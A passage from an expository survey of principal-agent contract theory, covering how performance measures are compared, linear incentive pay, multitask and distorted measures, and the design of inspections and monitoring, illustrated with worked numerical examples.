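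If payments can be anything, this set is the column space of E. A measure can induce every action that another can, for all agents and costs, exactly when its column space contains the other's. Suppose the books in the running example showed only whether the outcome was 0 or something better. Then u would have to be the same for a 1 as for a 7, and no contract could make hard work worthwhile for the agent. Error rates of 0.1 and 0.4 both allow every u, so comparing column spaces ranks them equally. Yet with a floor on pay, inducing hard work at an error rate of 0.4 costs 8.5, which is more than the work brings in.

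The column space does determine the principal's costs when the agent is risk-neutral and pay has no floor. Her expected payment for any action she can induce then only has to cover the agent's effort and outside option.

If payments cannot be negative, they can produce only a smaller set of u, called the conic span. One measure costs no more than a second for every risk-neutral agent whose pay has a floor if and only if the first measure's conic span contains the second's.

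When the agent is risk-averse, the size of the payments matters too. A large bonus is an inefficient reward if extra money beyond some point is worth little to him, and a large penalty may make him refuse the contract. Xia shows that measures should then be compared using utilities between 0 and 1. Each way of assigning these utilities to results gives a list of expected utilities, one for each action, and the set of all such lists is called a zonotope. One measure is at least as cheap as another in every moral hazard problem, whatever the agent's taste for risk, exactly when its zonotope contains the other's. Like Blackwell's ranking, this result requires that the agent's attitude to risk not depend on his action.

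In Xia's example, a project can turn out "left" or "right". A worker who chooses effort a, between 0 and 1, makes "right" happen with probability a at a cost of a². The firm wants a = 1, so his expected utility from pay must be at least 2 higher after "right" than after "left". Payments cannot be negative, and the firm can use one of three measures:

- Measure A reads L or R and is correct 70 percent of the time.
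- Measure B is blank half the time. Otherwise it reads L or R and is correct 80 percent of the time.
- Measure C reads L or R and marks each reading as strong or weak, with equal chances. Strong readings are correct 80 percent of the time and weak ones 60 percent.

The middle columns of the table give the matrix for each measure, with readings ordered from strongest L to strongest R. The last two columns give the firm's expected cost.

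| Measure | Probabilities after "left" (%) | Probabilities after "right" (%) | Cost, risk-neutral worker | Cost, utility √t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 30 | 30, 70 | 3.50 | 17.5 |
| B | 40, 50, 10 | 10, 50, 40 | 2.67 | 17.8 |
| C | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 2.67 | 15.5 |

All three measures have the same column space, so the firm can induce any effort with any of them. If the worker is risk-neutral, the firm should pay only for the reading that most strongly indicates "right". That reading is four times as likely after "right" as after "left" under B and C, but only 2.33 times as likely under A. The blanks in B do no harm because the firm can offset them with a larger bonus.

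Under A, the risk-averse worker needs 25 for an R, which he would get 70 percent of the time. Under B he needs 44.4, which he would get 40 percent of the time. B's larger, rarer bonus costs the firm slightly more on average, so neither A nor B is always better. C is always at least as good as B, because erasing C's weak readings turns it into B. With C, the firm can pay 33.7 for a strong R and 6.7 for a weak one, which reduces the worker's risk.

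### Why Blackwell's condition asks too much

The zonotope order compares measures by the pass-or-fail tests they allow. The principal can turn a measure into a test by sorting its readings into passes and fails, using a lottery for some of them if she likes. Each test gives a list of the chances of passing after each outcome, and the measure's zonotope is the set of all such lists. One measure is therefore better than another in this order if it can reproduce every test based on the other. Blackwell's condition requires it to reproduce all the other's readings at once.

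The two conditions are the same when there are only two possible outcomes, but they can differ when there are three or more. Xia illustrates this with an example from Nils Bertschinger and Johannes Rauh that has three outcomes. The first measure reveals the true outcome half the time and is blank otherwise. The second always rules out one of the two outcomes that did not happen, chosen at random. Someone who had to name an outcome that did not happen would prefer the second measure, because it would always give them a right answer. The second measure is therefore not a garbling of the first.

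But the first measure can reproduce any test based on the second. Call the outcomes 0, 1 and 7, and suppose an agent passes if the second measure rules out 0. He then passes half the time after a 1 or a 7 and never after a 0. The principal could give him the same chances by passing him when the first measure reveals a 1 or a 7. The other tests work similarly, so the first measure is at least as good in every moral hazard problem.

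In the running example, the principal can pay 6 when the first measure reveals a 7. The agent's expected pay for hard work is then 2.5, the same as if the principal always saw the outcome. With the second measure, the principal has to pay 6 when it rules out a 1, to make hard work better for the agent than ordinary effort. But an agent who idles would collect this payment half the time, so the principal also has to pay 5 when the measure rules out a 0. Hard work then costs the principal 5 on average and leaves her only 1, so she settles for ordinary effort.

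Blackwell's condition is stronger than necessary because it covers decisions with any number of options, whereas a principal chooses only one number, the payment, for each reading. The difference matters only if some of the better measure's readings are redundant, meaning that their columns in E are combinations of the others. Otherwise, the conic span order, the zonotope order and Blackwell's ranking all agree, as they do for the bookkeeper at any error rate below ½.

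### If someone else designs the measure

The principal and the agent want different things from the bookkeeper, and a third party, such as a regulator that sets reporting rules, might choose the measure instead. In *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) study which divisions of the surplus the third party could bring about. The third party chooses the probability of each signal after each action, and the principal then chooses the contract that is best for her. The third party has more freedom than a bookkeeper, because the signals can reveal more about the action than the outcome does.

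In their model, the agent can always do nothing, which costs nothing, produces nothing and earns him nothing. Let action 1 be the cheapest of his other actions, and let w₁ be its welfare. If the agent is risk-neutral and payments cannot be negative, the theorem states that a designer can bring about any division of the welfare of any action in which

- the agent gets at least 0, and
- the principal gets at least w₁, or at least 0 if w₁ is negative.

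No other division is possible, because the agent can refuse to work and the principal can ignore the signal and pay a flat wage of c₁ for action 1.

The designer needs only two signals, high and low. Suppose the designer wants the agent to choose action a and receive expected pay of s.

1. Action a and all costlier actions always produce the high signal.
2. All cheaper actions, other than doing nothing, produce the high signal with probability p = 1 − (cₐ − c₁)/s.
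3. The principal's best contract is then to pay s for the high signal and nothing for the low one.

Under this design, the agent has no reason to choose an action costlier than a, because it would bring him the same pay. The actions cheaper than a all bring the same expected pay as each other, so the only one he might choose is action 1. To keep him from switching to it, a bonus of t has to satisfy t − cₐ ≥ pt − c₁, or t ≥ s, so the principal can't get action a for less than s. The designer chooses p to make the evidence just weak enough for the agent to receive the intended amount.

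In the running example, idling corresponds to doing nothing and ordinary effort to action 1, so the principal must get at least 3. The designer can get hard work and divide its welfare of 4 in any way that respects this:

| Chance of a high signal after ordinary effort | Bonus | Principal keeps | Agent's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3/5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Depending on the bookkeeper's errors, the rent could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. It could not fall below 0.5 because no garbling of the outcome is better for the principal than the outcome itself. But a designer whose signals depend directly on the action can reduce the rent to zero.

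The principal is guaranteed 3 only if she can recognize idling. Suppose the designer could hide idling too, so that idling and ordinary effort both produced the high signal two-thirds of the time. To get hard work, the principal would then have to pay 6 for a high signal. The agent would keep the whole surplus of 4, and the principal would do no better by paying nothing and letting him idle.

Babichenko and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a risk-averse agent, although some of the surplus may then be lost to risk. In the running example with a risk-averse agent, a principal who saw the outcome exactly preferred ordinary effort, which left her 2.75. A designer could get the agent to work hard and leave the principal anything from 2.75 to 3.

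The designer's control over the agent's share depends entirely on the payment floor. If the principal can charge the agent, she lowers every payment until he is just willing to sign. The designer can still get the same actions as before, but the agent earns no rent.

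## Linear pay, noise and several tasks

Many workers earn a commission on their sales or a fixed sum for each item they make. These contracts are linear: they pay a constant share of the measured result, sometimes on top of a fixed wage. The theory so far gives little reason to expect them. In the standard model, the shape of the best contract depends on the likelihood ratio, and Holmström concluded that similar likelihood ratios could not explain why piece rates are so widespread.

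Economists nevertheless often assume linear pay. One reason is convenience. As Budde notes, linear models have exact solutions in cases where the general model is very hard to solve. Another reason is a 1987 theorem that gives conditions under which linear pay is best.

### Results that build up over time

Holmström attributed the complexity of the best contracts to the fact that the agent chooses only a single number, his effort, while the principal chooses a separate payment for every possible result. She can therefore exploit every detail of the probabilities, as she does with Mirrlees's penalties. In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmström and Milgrom (1987) gave the agent more choices by letting him work over a period of time and adjust his effort as he sees his results.

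An agent with this much freedom can take advantage of a threshold. Suppose a salesperson gets a bonus of 100 for any month he sells at least 10 units, and is going to sell 8 this month and 12 the next. If he persuades two customers to order early, he gets two bonuses instead of one, although the firm sells 20 units either way. With a commission of 10 per unit, he would earn 200 whatever the timing. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, cites the food company H.J. Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying in advance for services, at some cost to the firm.

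In the simplest version of the 1987 model, an agent sells either one unit or nothing each day. Effort raises his chance of a sale and costs him money. The principal pays him at the end, and his utility is 1 − e^(−r(pay − total cost of effort)), where r measures his risk aversion, which does not depend on his wealth. The argument works backwards from the last day.

1. By the last day, the agent's earlier pay and costs only multiply the exponential term by a number he can no longer change. A given bonus for a sale that day therefore induces the same effort whether he has done well or badly so far.
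2. The principal's problem on the last day is also the same whatever has happened, so the best base pay and bonus for that day do not depend on the past.
3. The last day is then worth a fixed amount to each of them, so the same reasoning applies to the day before, and to every earlier day.

The agent ends up with the same base pay every day and the same bonus for every sale. His total pay is therefore a linear function of his total sales, regardless of when he made them.

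In the continuous version, the agent's running total drifts upwards at a rate equal to his effort, while small random shocks push it up and down (a Brownian motion). The best contract is linear in the final total, and the agent works at a constant rate. The final total is normally distributed around his effort, as in Mirrlees's example, but the penalties from that example no longer work because the agent can watch the total build up and adjust his effort.

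### What the theorem needs

In *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, Edmans and Gabaix list the assumptions as exponential utility, a monetary cost of effort, normally distributed noise and continuous time. Gibbons adds that each day's effort must affect only that day's results, and calls the assumptions "quite strong".

Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, point out that if a day can end in more than two ways, the backward argument makes pay linear in the number of times each result occurs, but not necessarily in profit. Two days with a profit of 1 might earn the agent more or less than one day with 0 and one with 2. Holmström and Milgrom obtained pay that is linear in profit only in continuous time, for a principal who sees only the running total. Hellwig and Schmidt show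 that such pay is also approximately optimal with many short periods, if the principal sees only the final total and the agent can secretly destroy some of the profit.

They also observe that manipulation plays no part in much of the 1987 analysis. The backward argument works because the agent faces the same situation every day. Gaming is still a good reason to avoid thresholds, but the theorem's proof doesn't depend on it.

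Small changes to the model can undo the result. In *Randomization in dynamic principal-agent problems*, Müller lets the agent revise his effort only at fixed intervals. However short the intervals, the principal can get as close as she likes to the first-best with a random spot check and a step in pay. Sannikov (2008) finds that in a long relationship, the best contract resembles the linear one only over short stretches of time. Holmström and Milgrom later wrote that their model best suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

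Other models also lead to linear pay. Edmans and Gabaix do without all four assumptions on their list in a model where the agent sees the noise before he acts, and the contract is linear if effort has a monetary cost. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) considers an agent who can gamble with the output at no cost. He would gamble wherever extra output raised his pay at an increasing rate. If he is risk-neutral and his pay has a floor, linear pay is best for the principal. Other economists justify linear pay as protection for a principal who does not know what the agent can do.

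Where none of this applies, linear pay leaves the principal with less than the best contract would. In the running example, with a risk-neutral agent and no negative payments, the agent works hard only if he gets at least half of the reward. The principal then keeps 3, whereas she could keep 3.5 by paying only for a 7. She could also keep 3 by giving him a quarter and settling for ordinary effort. If she has to pay a share of what the careless bookkeeper records, any errors make ordinary effort the better choice for her. With the best contract, she would still prefer hard work at error rates up to 1/8.

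### The best share

Suppose output is a + ε, where a is effort and ε is normally distributed noise with an average of zero and a variance of s². Effort costs the agent ca²/2. He receives a fixed wage w plus a share b of output. With exponential utility, a normally distributed income is worth its average minus r/2 times its variance. The contract is therefore worth

w + ba − ca²/2 − rb²s²/2

to him, where the last term is the premium he needs for bearing risk. The best share follows in four steps.

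1. The agent raises his effort until its marginal cost, ca, equals his share, b. So a = b/c.
2. The principal expects to keep (1 − b)a − w. When her payoff and his are added, w cancels out and the total is a − ca²/2 − rb²s²/2. She can adjust w until he is just willing to sign, so she wants this total to be as large as possible.
3. Substituting a = b/c gives b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²s²/2.
4. This is largest when 1/c − b/c − rbs² = 0, or

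b = 1/(1 + rcs²).

The table uses r = 2, c = 1 and an outside option of zero. Effort equals the share because c is 1.

| Variance of output | Share and effort | Risk premium | Fixed wage | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.07 | −0.28 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Without noise, the agent buys the project for 0.50 and keeps all the output. As the noise increases, he gets a smaller share and eventually a fixed wage. The total surplus is b/(2c), so the best share, b, is also the fraction of the first-best surplus that the contract achieves. The agent's risk premium is highest at a variance of 0.5. Above that, the principal cuts the agent's share so much that the agent bears less risk, even though output is noisier.

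The agent's share should also be smaller if the agent is more risk-averse or if effort responds less to pay. The response is 1/c, so if c doubles, the same share produces half as much effort but imposes the same risk. A better outside option raises the fixed wage without changing the share.

The formula doesn't suit an agent whose pay can't fall below a minimum. At a variance of 0.5, the contract gives the agent half the output and no fixed wage. Output is negative about 24 percent of the time, and the agent would then owe the principal money.

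The model remains a standard test case. In *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization*, Galanti, Bookseller and Ray (2025) present an algorithm for contracts whose solution has no formula. To test it, they checked that it reproduces this model's known solution for a wide range of values of r, c and s.

### Errors in the measure

Now suppose the principal can't pay on output itself, only on a reading of it that contains an independent error with an average of zero and a variance of τ². The variance of the agent's pay becomes b²(s² + τ²), and nothing else in the calculation changes. The best share is

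b = 1/(1 + rc(s² + τ²)).

Measurement error therefore enters the formula exactly as production noise does. With r = 2 and c = 1, the agent should get a third of measured output whether production noise has a variance of 1 and measurement is exact, or each kind of noise has a variance of 0.5. The surplus is also the same, because neither kind of noise changes average output and the principal is risk-neutral. The two kinds of noise had different effects in the running example because making hard work less likely to succeed also lowered the principal's average income.

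The formula's prediction that noisier measurement calls for a smaller share may not hold when the uncertainty is about which actions are productive. In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), Canice Prendergast imagines a construction company that knows Canada well but is new to Armenia. It can measure a manager's performance more precisely in Canada, so the formula predicts a larger share there. Prendergast argues that the share should be larger in Armenia, because a manager in an unfamiliar place needs a reason to respond to what he finds. Holmström notes that, in practice, higher risk often goes with stronger incentives.

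A principal with two readings of effort should use both. Suppose their errors are independent, with variances s₁² and s₂², and she pays the agent b₁ per unit of the first reading and b₂ per unit of the second. The agent's effort depends only on the sum b₁ + b₂, while the variance of his pay is b₁²s₁² + b₂²s₂². For a given sum, this variance is smallest when b₁s₁² = b₂s₂², so the weight on each reading should be proportional to its precision, 1/variance.

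For example, if the variances are 0.5 and 1, the first reading should get twice the weight of the second. Together they are as good as one reading with a variance of 1/3. The best total share is 0.6, split into 0.4 and 0.2, which gives a surplus of 0.30. Using only the first reading would give a surplus of 0.25.

Two bookkeepers who measure the same harvest are less useful, because the same luck with the weather affects both readings. If production noise and each bookkeeper's errors all have a variance of 0.5, a second bookkeeper lowers the total variance from 1 to 0.75 and raises the share from 1/3 to 0.4. The share cannot rise above 1/2, however many more she hires.

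### When one task is easier to measure

Most jobs involve several tasks. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to teach what the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, so they preferred a fixed wage. The opponents can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

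Suppose a teacher puts effort e₁ into basic skills and e₂ into reasoning, at a cost of

½e₁² + ½e₂² + ½e₁e₂ − 1.5(e₁ + e₂).

With the third term, effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. The last term means the teacher likes the work up to a point and will do some of it without a bonus. A test measures e₁ exactly, but nothing measures e₂. Each unit of e₁ is worth 1 to the school. The teacher gets a fixed wage and a bonus of b for each unit of e₁.

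| Bonus b | Effort on basic skills | Effort on reasoning | Surplus compared with flat pay, if reasoning is worth 1 | Surplus compared with flat pay, if reasoning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.67 |

If basic skills were the teacher's only task, the best bonus would equal their full value, 1. With two tasks, each extra unit of effort on basic skills takes half a unit away from reasoning. If reasoning is worth 1, the extra unit has a net value of ½, so the best bonus is ½, and a bonus of 1 is no better than flat pay. If reasoning is worth 2, the net value is zero and flat pay is best, even though the test is exact and the teacher responds strongly to the bonus.

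In general, if the tasks are worth p₁ and p₂, the interaction term in the cost is ke₁e₂ and the test has an error variance of s², the best bonus is

b = (p₁ − kp₂)/(1 + rs²(1 − k²)).

A negative k means teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, which justifies a larger bonus. If reasoning were worth 3 in the example, the formula would give −½, a penalty for high scores. But a teacher who could lower the scores without effort would do so, so the best bonus would be zero.

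The conflict is sharpest when the agent only has to divide his time. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can check whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her without them. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours and doesn't care how he divides them, so for a flat fee he is willing to divide them as she likes. Even a tiny bonus for punctuality would lead him to put all his time into speed. Flat pay is therefore best even if he is risk-neutral. Commercial construction contracts often reward timely completion, which Holmström and Milgrom attribute to commercial buyers' greater ability to specify and check quality.

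With a noisy measure of quality, the principal can reward both tasks, but she has to pay the same rate for each or the agent will drop the one that pays less. Suppose the job is worth 2√(e₁e₂), total effort e₁ + e₂ costs the agent half its square, the agent's risk aversion r is 2, and the measure of quality has a variance of 1. The agent should then get 1/3 per unit of effort on each task. If the first task, which is measured exactly, were the only one, it would justify a rate of 1.

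The principal can therefore encourage a task that is hard to measure either by rewarding it, however imprecisely, or by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. In another of Holmström and Milgrom's models, a principal who divides many small tasks between two agents should give one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the rest, with weak incentives. They also argue that an employer has more reason to restrict private business during working hours when pay is flat, because an employee on a high commission already has a reason to do his job.

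If the principal can observe some of the agent's actions, such as his hours, she may not need to tie the size of his bonus to them. Chen, Chen and Rietzke (2019) show in *Simple Contracts under Observable and Hidden Actions* that she can require those actions and pay according to results, as long as she can impose a severe enough punishment if the agent doesn't comply.

### A precise measure of the wrong thing

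A measure can also reward the wrong work even when it is free of noise. Economists call such a measure distorted, an idea George Baker developed in a 1992 paper. At Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. A count of new accounts would have been accurate, but Holmström reports that the fake ones brought in only $2.6 million, while the bank paid $185 million in penalties.

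In Holmström's simplest example, the principal values only useful effort, a₁, but the measure is a₁ + a₂, where a₂ is manipulation. If the two efforts cost the agent ½a₁² + ½a₂² and he gets a share b of the measure, he sets both equal to b. The surplus is then b − b², which is largest when b is ½. At a share of 1, useful effort would be at its first-best level, but the cost of manipulation would reduce the surplus to zero.

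The table compares this measure with one that responds only to useful effort but has a noise variance of 0.5. The agent's risk aversion is 2, and the first-best surplus is 1/2.

| | Noisy measure | Distorted measure |
|---|---|---|
| Best share | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Loss from too little useful effort | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Loss from risk | 1/8 | 0 |
| Loss from useless effort | 0 | 1/8 |
| Remaining surplus | 1/4 | 1/4 |

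The losses from noise and distortion are the same size here, but they have different remedies. Noise would not matter to a risk-neutral agent, and independent repeated readings would average it out. Neither change would reduce the distortion, because the agent would still earn as much from manipulation as from useful work.

Gibbons gives the general formula for a risk-neutral agent with the same effort costs. If the principal values f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and the measure is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, the best share is

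b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²).

If θ is the angle between the vectors (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), the best contract achieves a fraction cos²θ of the first-best surplus. The angle in Holmström's example is 45 degrees, so the fraction is one half. The lengths of the vectors affect the best rate of pay but not this fraction, since doubling the measure only halves that rate.

A measure that closely tracks the principal's income can still be badly distorted. Gibbons, following Baker, gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price. The business cycle moves both, so they may be highly correlated, but a manager whose pay depends on earnings has no reason to care about the long run. In the extreme case, the principal's income is one effort, a₁, plus noise, and the measure is another effort, a₂, plus the same noise. If the agent's efforts are constant, income and the measure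 are perfectly correlated, yet paying on the measure produces no useful effort.

A principal who has both measures in the table should combine them. The best contract pays 1/3 on each, which raises useful effort to 2/3, lowers manipulation to 1/3 and increases the surplus from 1/4 to 1/3.

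## Choosing how much to monitor

So far, the principal has used whatever signals she was given. In practice she can often choose how closely to watch. A shop owner can send inspectors, and an employer can review more or fewer of a worker's calls. Watching costs money, so she has to compare that cost with what watching saves in pay.

### Random inspection

In the late 1970s, Milton Harris and Artur Raviv studied contracts in which a monitor reports on the agent's action. The principal pays the agent according to an agreed schedule if the report is acceptable, and a lower fixed amount if it isn't. Holmström observed that if the monitor sees the action exactly and penalties are unlimited, the monitor rarely has to check.

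Suppose shirking saves the agent g, a check always detects it, and the penalty costs him F. If the principal checks with probability p, she deters shirking when pF ≥ g, so she needs

p ≥ g/F.

If each check costs k, the principal spends an average of kg/F on monitoring, which approaches zero as the penalty F grows. An agent who does his job never pays the penalty, so she doesn't have to compensate him for risk. But if the law or the agent's wealth caps the penalty, she must check with probability at least g divided by the cap.

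In the running example with a risk-neutral agent, suppose the principal pays 2 for a result of 1 or 7 and nothing for a 0. Ordinary effort costs the agent 1 less than hard work. If she checks and catches him making only ordinary effort, he loses his pay of 2 and owes a fine. If she cannot fine him, she has to check half the time. With a fine of 8 she can check one time in ten, and with a fine of 98 one time in a hundred.

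The principal can also check less often if she uses the result as evidence. Suppose she pays 2.4 for a 7 and nothing otherwise. Hard work then earns the agent 2 on average, which just covers his cost. Ordinary effort would earn him 1.2 at a cost of 1, a gain of 0.2, and checking one time in six is enough to remove that gain, even without a fine. She keeps 4 − k/6, compared with 3.5 if she never checks and pays 3 for a 7. If a check costs more than 2.4, she does better to check less and pay more for a 7, and if it costs more than 3.75, she stops checking.

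The principal has to commit to the inspection rate as well as the pay. By the time an inspection is due, she expects the agent to have complied, so she would expect to pay for it and find nothing. But if the agent knew she would skip the inspection, he would shirk.

### Which results to audit

The principal may also be able to see a first signal before deciding whether to investigate further. Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification explains why she might investigate only bad results. An entrepreneur sees his output and reports it to an investor, who can verify the report at a cost. If the investor commits in advance to which reports she will verify, the contract can be derived in three steps.

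1. The entrepreneur must owe the same amount, D, after every report that she does not verify. Otherwise he would always make whichever of those reports cost him least.
2. He cannot owe more than D after a report that she does verify, or he would make an unverified one instead.
3. If she takes all the output whenever he reports less than D, she collects as much as possible from the bad results. She can then set D, and so the chance of an audit, as low as possible.

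This is a debt contract, and the audit is like a bankruptcy. Suppose output is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10, an audit costs 1, and the investor needs 2.8 on average after paying for audits. A debt of 4 is enough. She audits 40 percent of the time, and the entrepreneur keeps 1.8 on average. If he gave her a share of output instead, she would have to audit every time, and he would keep only 1.2 on average. Townsend noted that auditing low reports at random could be cheaper still.

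In Townsend's model the output is hidden, but a similar pattern can arise when effort is hidden. *Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) cites a 1986 paper by Ronald Dye in which the principal sees one signal for free and can buy another. Under certain conditions, she buys the second signal only if the first is low enough.

The supervisor's reports discussed earlier show why. Each report was good 80 percent of the time after hard work and 40 percent of the time after ordinary effort. With the risk-averse agent and no floor on pay, an informative report is worth about 0.85 to the principal if she buys it after a result of 1, but only about 0.03 if she buys it after a 7. An agent who works hard seldom produces a 1, so she seldom has to buy the report. It also lets her reserve the heaviest penalty for the cases that look most like slacking.

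The answer is the opposite for a risk-neutral agent who cannot be charged. The report is worthless after a result of 1, as before, but worth up to 0.60 after a result of 7. Auditing a result makes sense only if the audit could change what the agent receives.

### Recent inspection contracts

In *Contracts with Inspections*, Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024) let the principal inspect particular actions. Each inspection shows only whether the agent took the inspected action. The principal commits in advance to a payment for success and to the probability of each inspection, and she can withhold the payment only if an inspection shows that the agent didn't take the action she asked for.

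The last condition, that pay cannot depend on whether the principal inspects, excludes a trivial solution. Without it, she could inspect with a tiny probability ε and pay the agent his cost divided by ε only when an inspection confirmed that he had done the work. She would get nearly the whole surplus, but he would have to accept a contract that almost never paid him.

In one example, success is worth 1. Idling costs nothing and succeeds 10 percent of the time, moderate effort costs 0.1 and succeeds half the time, and full effort costs 0.35 and always succeeds. Inspecting for full effort costs 0.1, and inspecting for anything else is too expensive to be useful.

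| Inspection | Payment for success | Inspection rate | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always | 0.35 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Random | 0.375 | 1/3 | 0.59 |

The published figures for random inspection are a payment of 0.35, a rate of 3/7 and a profit of 0.61. But under that contract the agent would do better to idle, because idling would gain him 0.02 on average from lucky successes and full effort would gain him nothing. The random contract in the table makes all three actions equally attractive to him.

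Ezra and colleagues show that the advantage of random inspection over fixed inspection can grow in proportion to the number of actions. They also give an efficient way to find the best random scheme when each additional inspection adds less to the cost than the one before.

An inspection may reveal only part of what the agent did. In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023), the agent chooses how hard to work and whether to take a costly safety precaution, such as storing customers' data securely. An inspection shows whether he took the precaution but not how hard he worked. The principal commits to an inspection rate and a share of the reward, and the agent gets nothing if he fails an inspection or if his negligence causes harm.

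Pay alone may not make the agent careful. Suppose the reward averages 10, the precaution costs 1, and skipping it causes harm 5 percent of the time. Even an agent who kept the whole reward would lose only 0.5 on average by skipping it. If his effort is fixed and he gets half the reward, the principal has to inspect at least 16 percent of the time. If he gets 80 percent, she can inspect only 8 percent of the time, because he has more to lose.

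Fallah and Jordan find that when inspections become more expensive, the principal inspects less and pays more. When the precaution becomes more expensive, she also pays more, but she may inspect more or less, since the higher pay also gives the agent a reason to be careful. With many agents and a limited number of inspectors, she may leave a large share of the agents uninspected and concentrate on those cheapest to inspect. An agent can therefore benefit from making himself hard to inspect.

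### Watching until the evidence is clear

In these models, a single inspection shows what the agent did. Often, though, the principal can only collect weak evidence, such as one customer's opinion after another, and has to decide when to stop. Georgiadis and Szentes study a principal who can buy any number of independent signals at a constant price. The agent is risk-averse, chooses his effort once and must be paid at least a minimum wage.

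In this model, the signals form a running total that drifts upwards at a rate equal to effort, a, with random shocks. Watching it costs the principal 1 per unit of time. If she wants effort a*, the score at time t is the total minus a* × t, which is how far the total is ahead of what she would expect from that effort. The main result is that she should set an upper and a lower threshold and stop watching when the score reaches either. She pays a bonus if it reaches the upper threshold and only the minimum wage if it reaches the lower one.

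The argument has four steps.

1. For any stopping rule, only the final score should affect pay, because the path by which the total got there contains no further evidence about effort.
2. If the agent works as intended, the final score averages zero and the average time spent watching equals its variance. She can also produce any distribution with an average of zero and a finite variance by choosing when to stop. Her problem is therefore to choose a distribution of scores at a price equal to its variance.
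3. Let λ be the value to her of a unit of incentive. Stopping at score s and paying w costs her, after subtracting the incentive it provides, w − λs·u(w) + s². She wants this to be as low as possible on average.
4. Plotted against s, this net cost has a hump. Around the hump, she does better to keep watching and end up at one of two scores on either side of it. The cheapest pair consists of the points where a straight line touches the curve from below.

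The hump appears where the bonus begins. Stronger evidence there lets the principal motivate the agent at lower cost, and this saving exceeds the cost of watching longer. At low scores she already pays the minimum, so more evidence doesn't bring this saving. At high scores each increase in the bonus matters less to the agent, so the cost of watching again exceeds the saving.

For example, suppose the agent's utility is the logarithm of his pay, the minimum wage is 1, and the last unit of effort lowers his utility by 1. The table compares the contract that uses thresholds with the best contract in which monitoring lasts for a fixed period and pay rises with the final score.

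| | Two thresholds | Fixed period |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of watching | 1.56 | 1.98 |
| Average pay | 2.26 | 2.75 |
| Total | 3.82 | 4.73 |

The thresholds are −0.54 and 2.87. The agent's score reaches the upper one about 16 percent of the time, and the agent is then paid 8.9. Two wages are best here because the principal can decide when to stop monitoring as she goes. If she had to choose the monitoring period in advance, the score could take any value, and so pay could take any value above the minimum.

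The result holds for logarithmic utility and for other utility functions with enough risk aversion, including those with constant relative risk aversion above 1/2. Below 1/2, no optimal contract exists, because the principal can get as close as she likes to the first-best by monitoring very little and promising an enormous bonus for an extremely high score. This scheme is the reverse of Mirrlees's penalties and just as unrealistic. The method also relies on the first-order approach, which Georgiadis and Szentes justify when the marginal cost of effort rises steeply enough.

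When the principal wants more effort, she watches the agent longer and pays a larger bonus. In simulations, when watching becomes more expensive, she watches less and pays a larger bonus more often.

An extension of the model gives the principal a free signal at the start, such as a firm's accounts. She buys more evidence only if this signal is neither very good nor very bad, and otherwise pays according to the signal alone. In Dye's model, by contrast, the principal investigates low results.

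### Sorting performance into grades

A firm may already have performance data but find it expensive to process. Call centres, for example, record calls and pay for software that turns them into ratings. In Li and Yang (2018), *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, the principal sorts performance data into grades and pays more for a finer classification. The agent either works, which brings disutility c, or shirks.

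The principal should sort the data into grades by likelihood ratio. If one grade contained both strong and weak evidence of work while a lower-paid grade contained evidence in between, she could improve the contract by swapping some data between the two. The grades therefore cover successive ranges of evidence, and pay rises with each grade.

In one of their examples, the agent's utility is √w and the likelihood ratio term, 1 minus the probability of the data under shirking divided by its probability under work, is equally likely to be anything from −1/2 to 1/2 if he works. The best dividing lines between N grades are at (2n − 1)/(4N − 2), for n from 1 to N − 1. Average pay is then:

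| Number of grades | Average pay |
|---|---|
| 2 | 27c² |
| 3 | 25c² |
| 4 | 24.5c² |
| No limit | 24c² |

With two grades, the top third of results earn a bonus of 81c² and the rest earn nothing, so the expected bonus is 27c². With three, the top fifth earn 100c², the next fifth earn 25c² and the rest earn nothing, which lowers the expected bonus to 25c². All further grades together would save only another c², so a coarse scale can be cheaper overall even if the cost of processing finer grades is modest.

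In general, when information costs less to process, the principal uses more of it and average pay falls. Li and Yang point out that manufacturers with better access to information technology use finer performance scales. In their model, the principal may use many grades because the evidence already exists and she pays only to sort it. In Georgiadis and Szentes's model, the principal pays to collect the evidence and stops collecting once she can assign one of two wages.

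### When data are abundant

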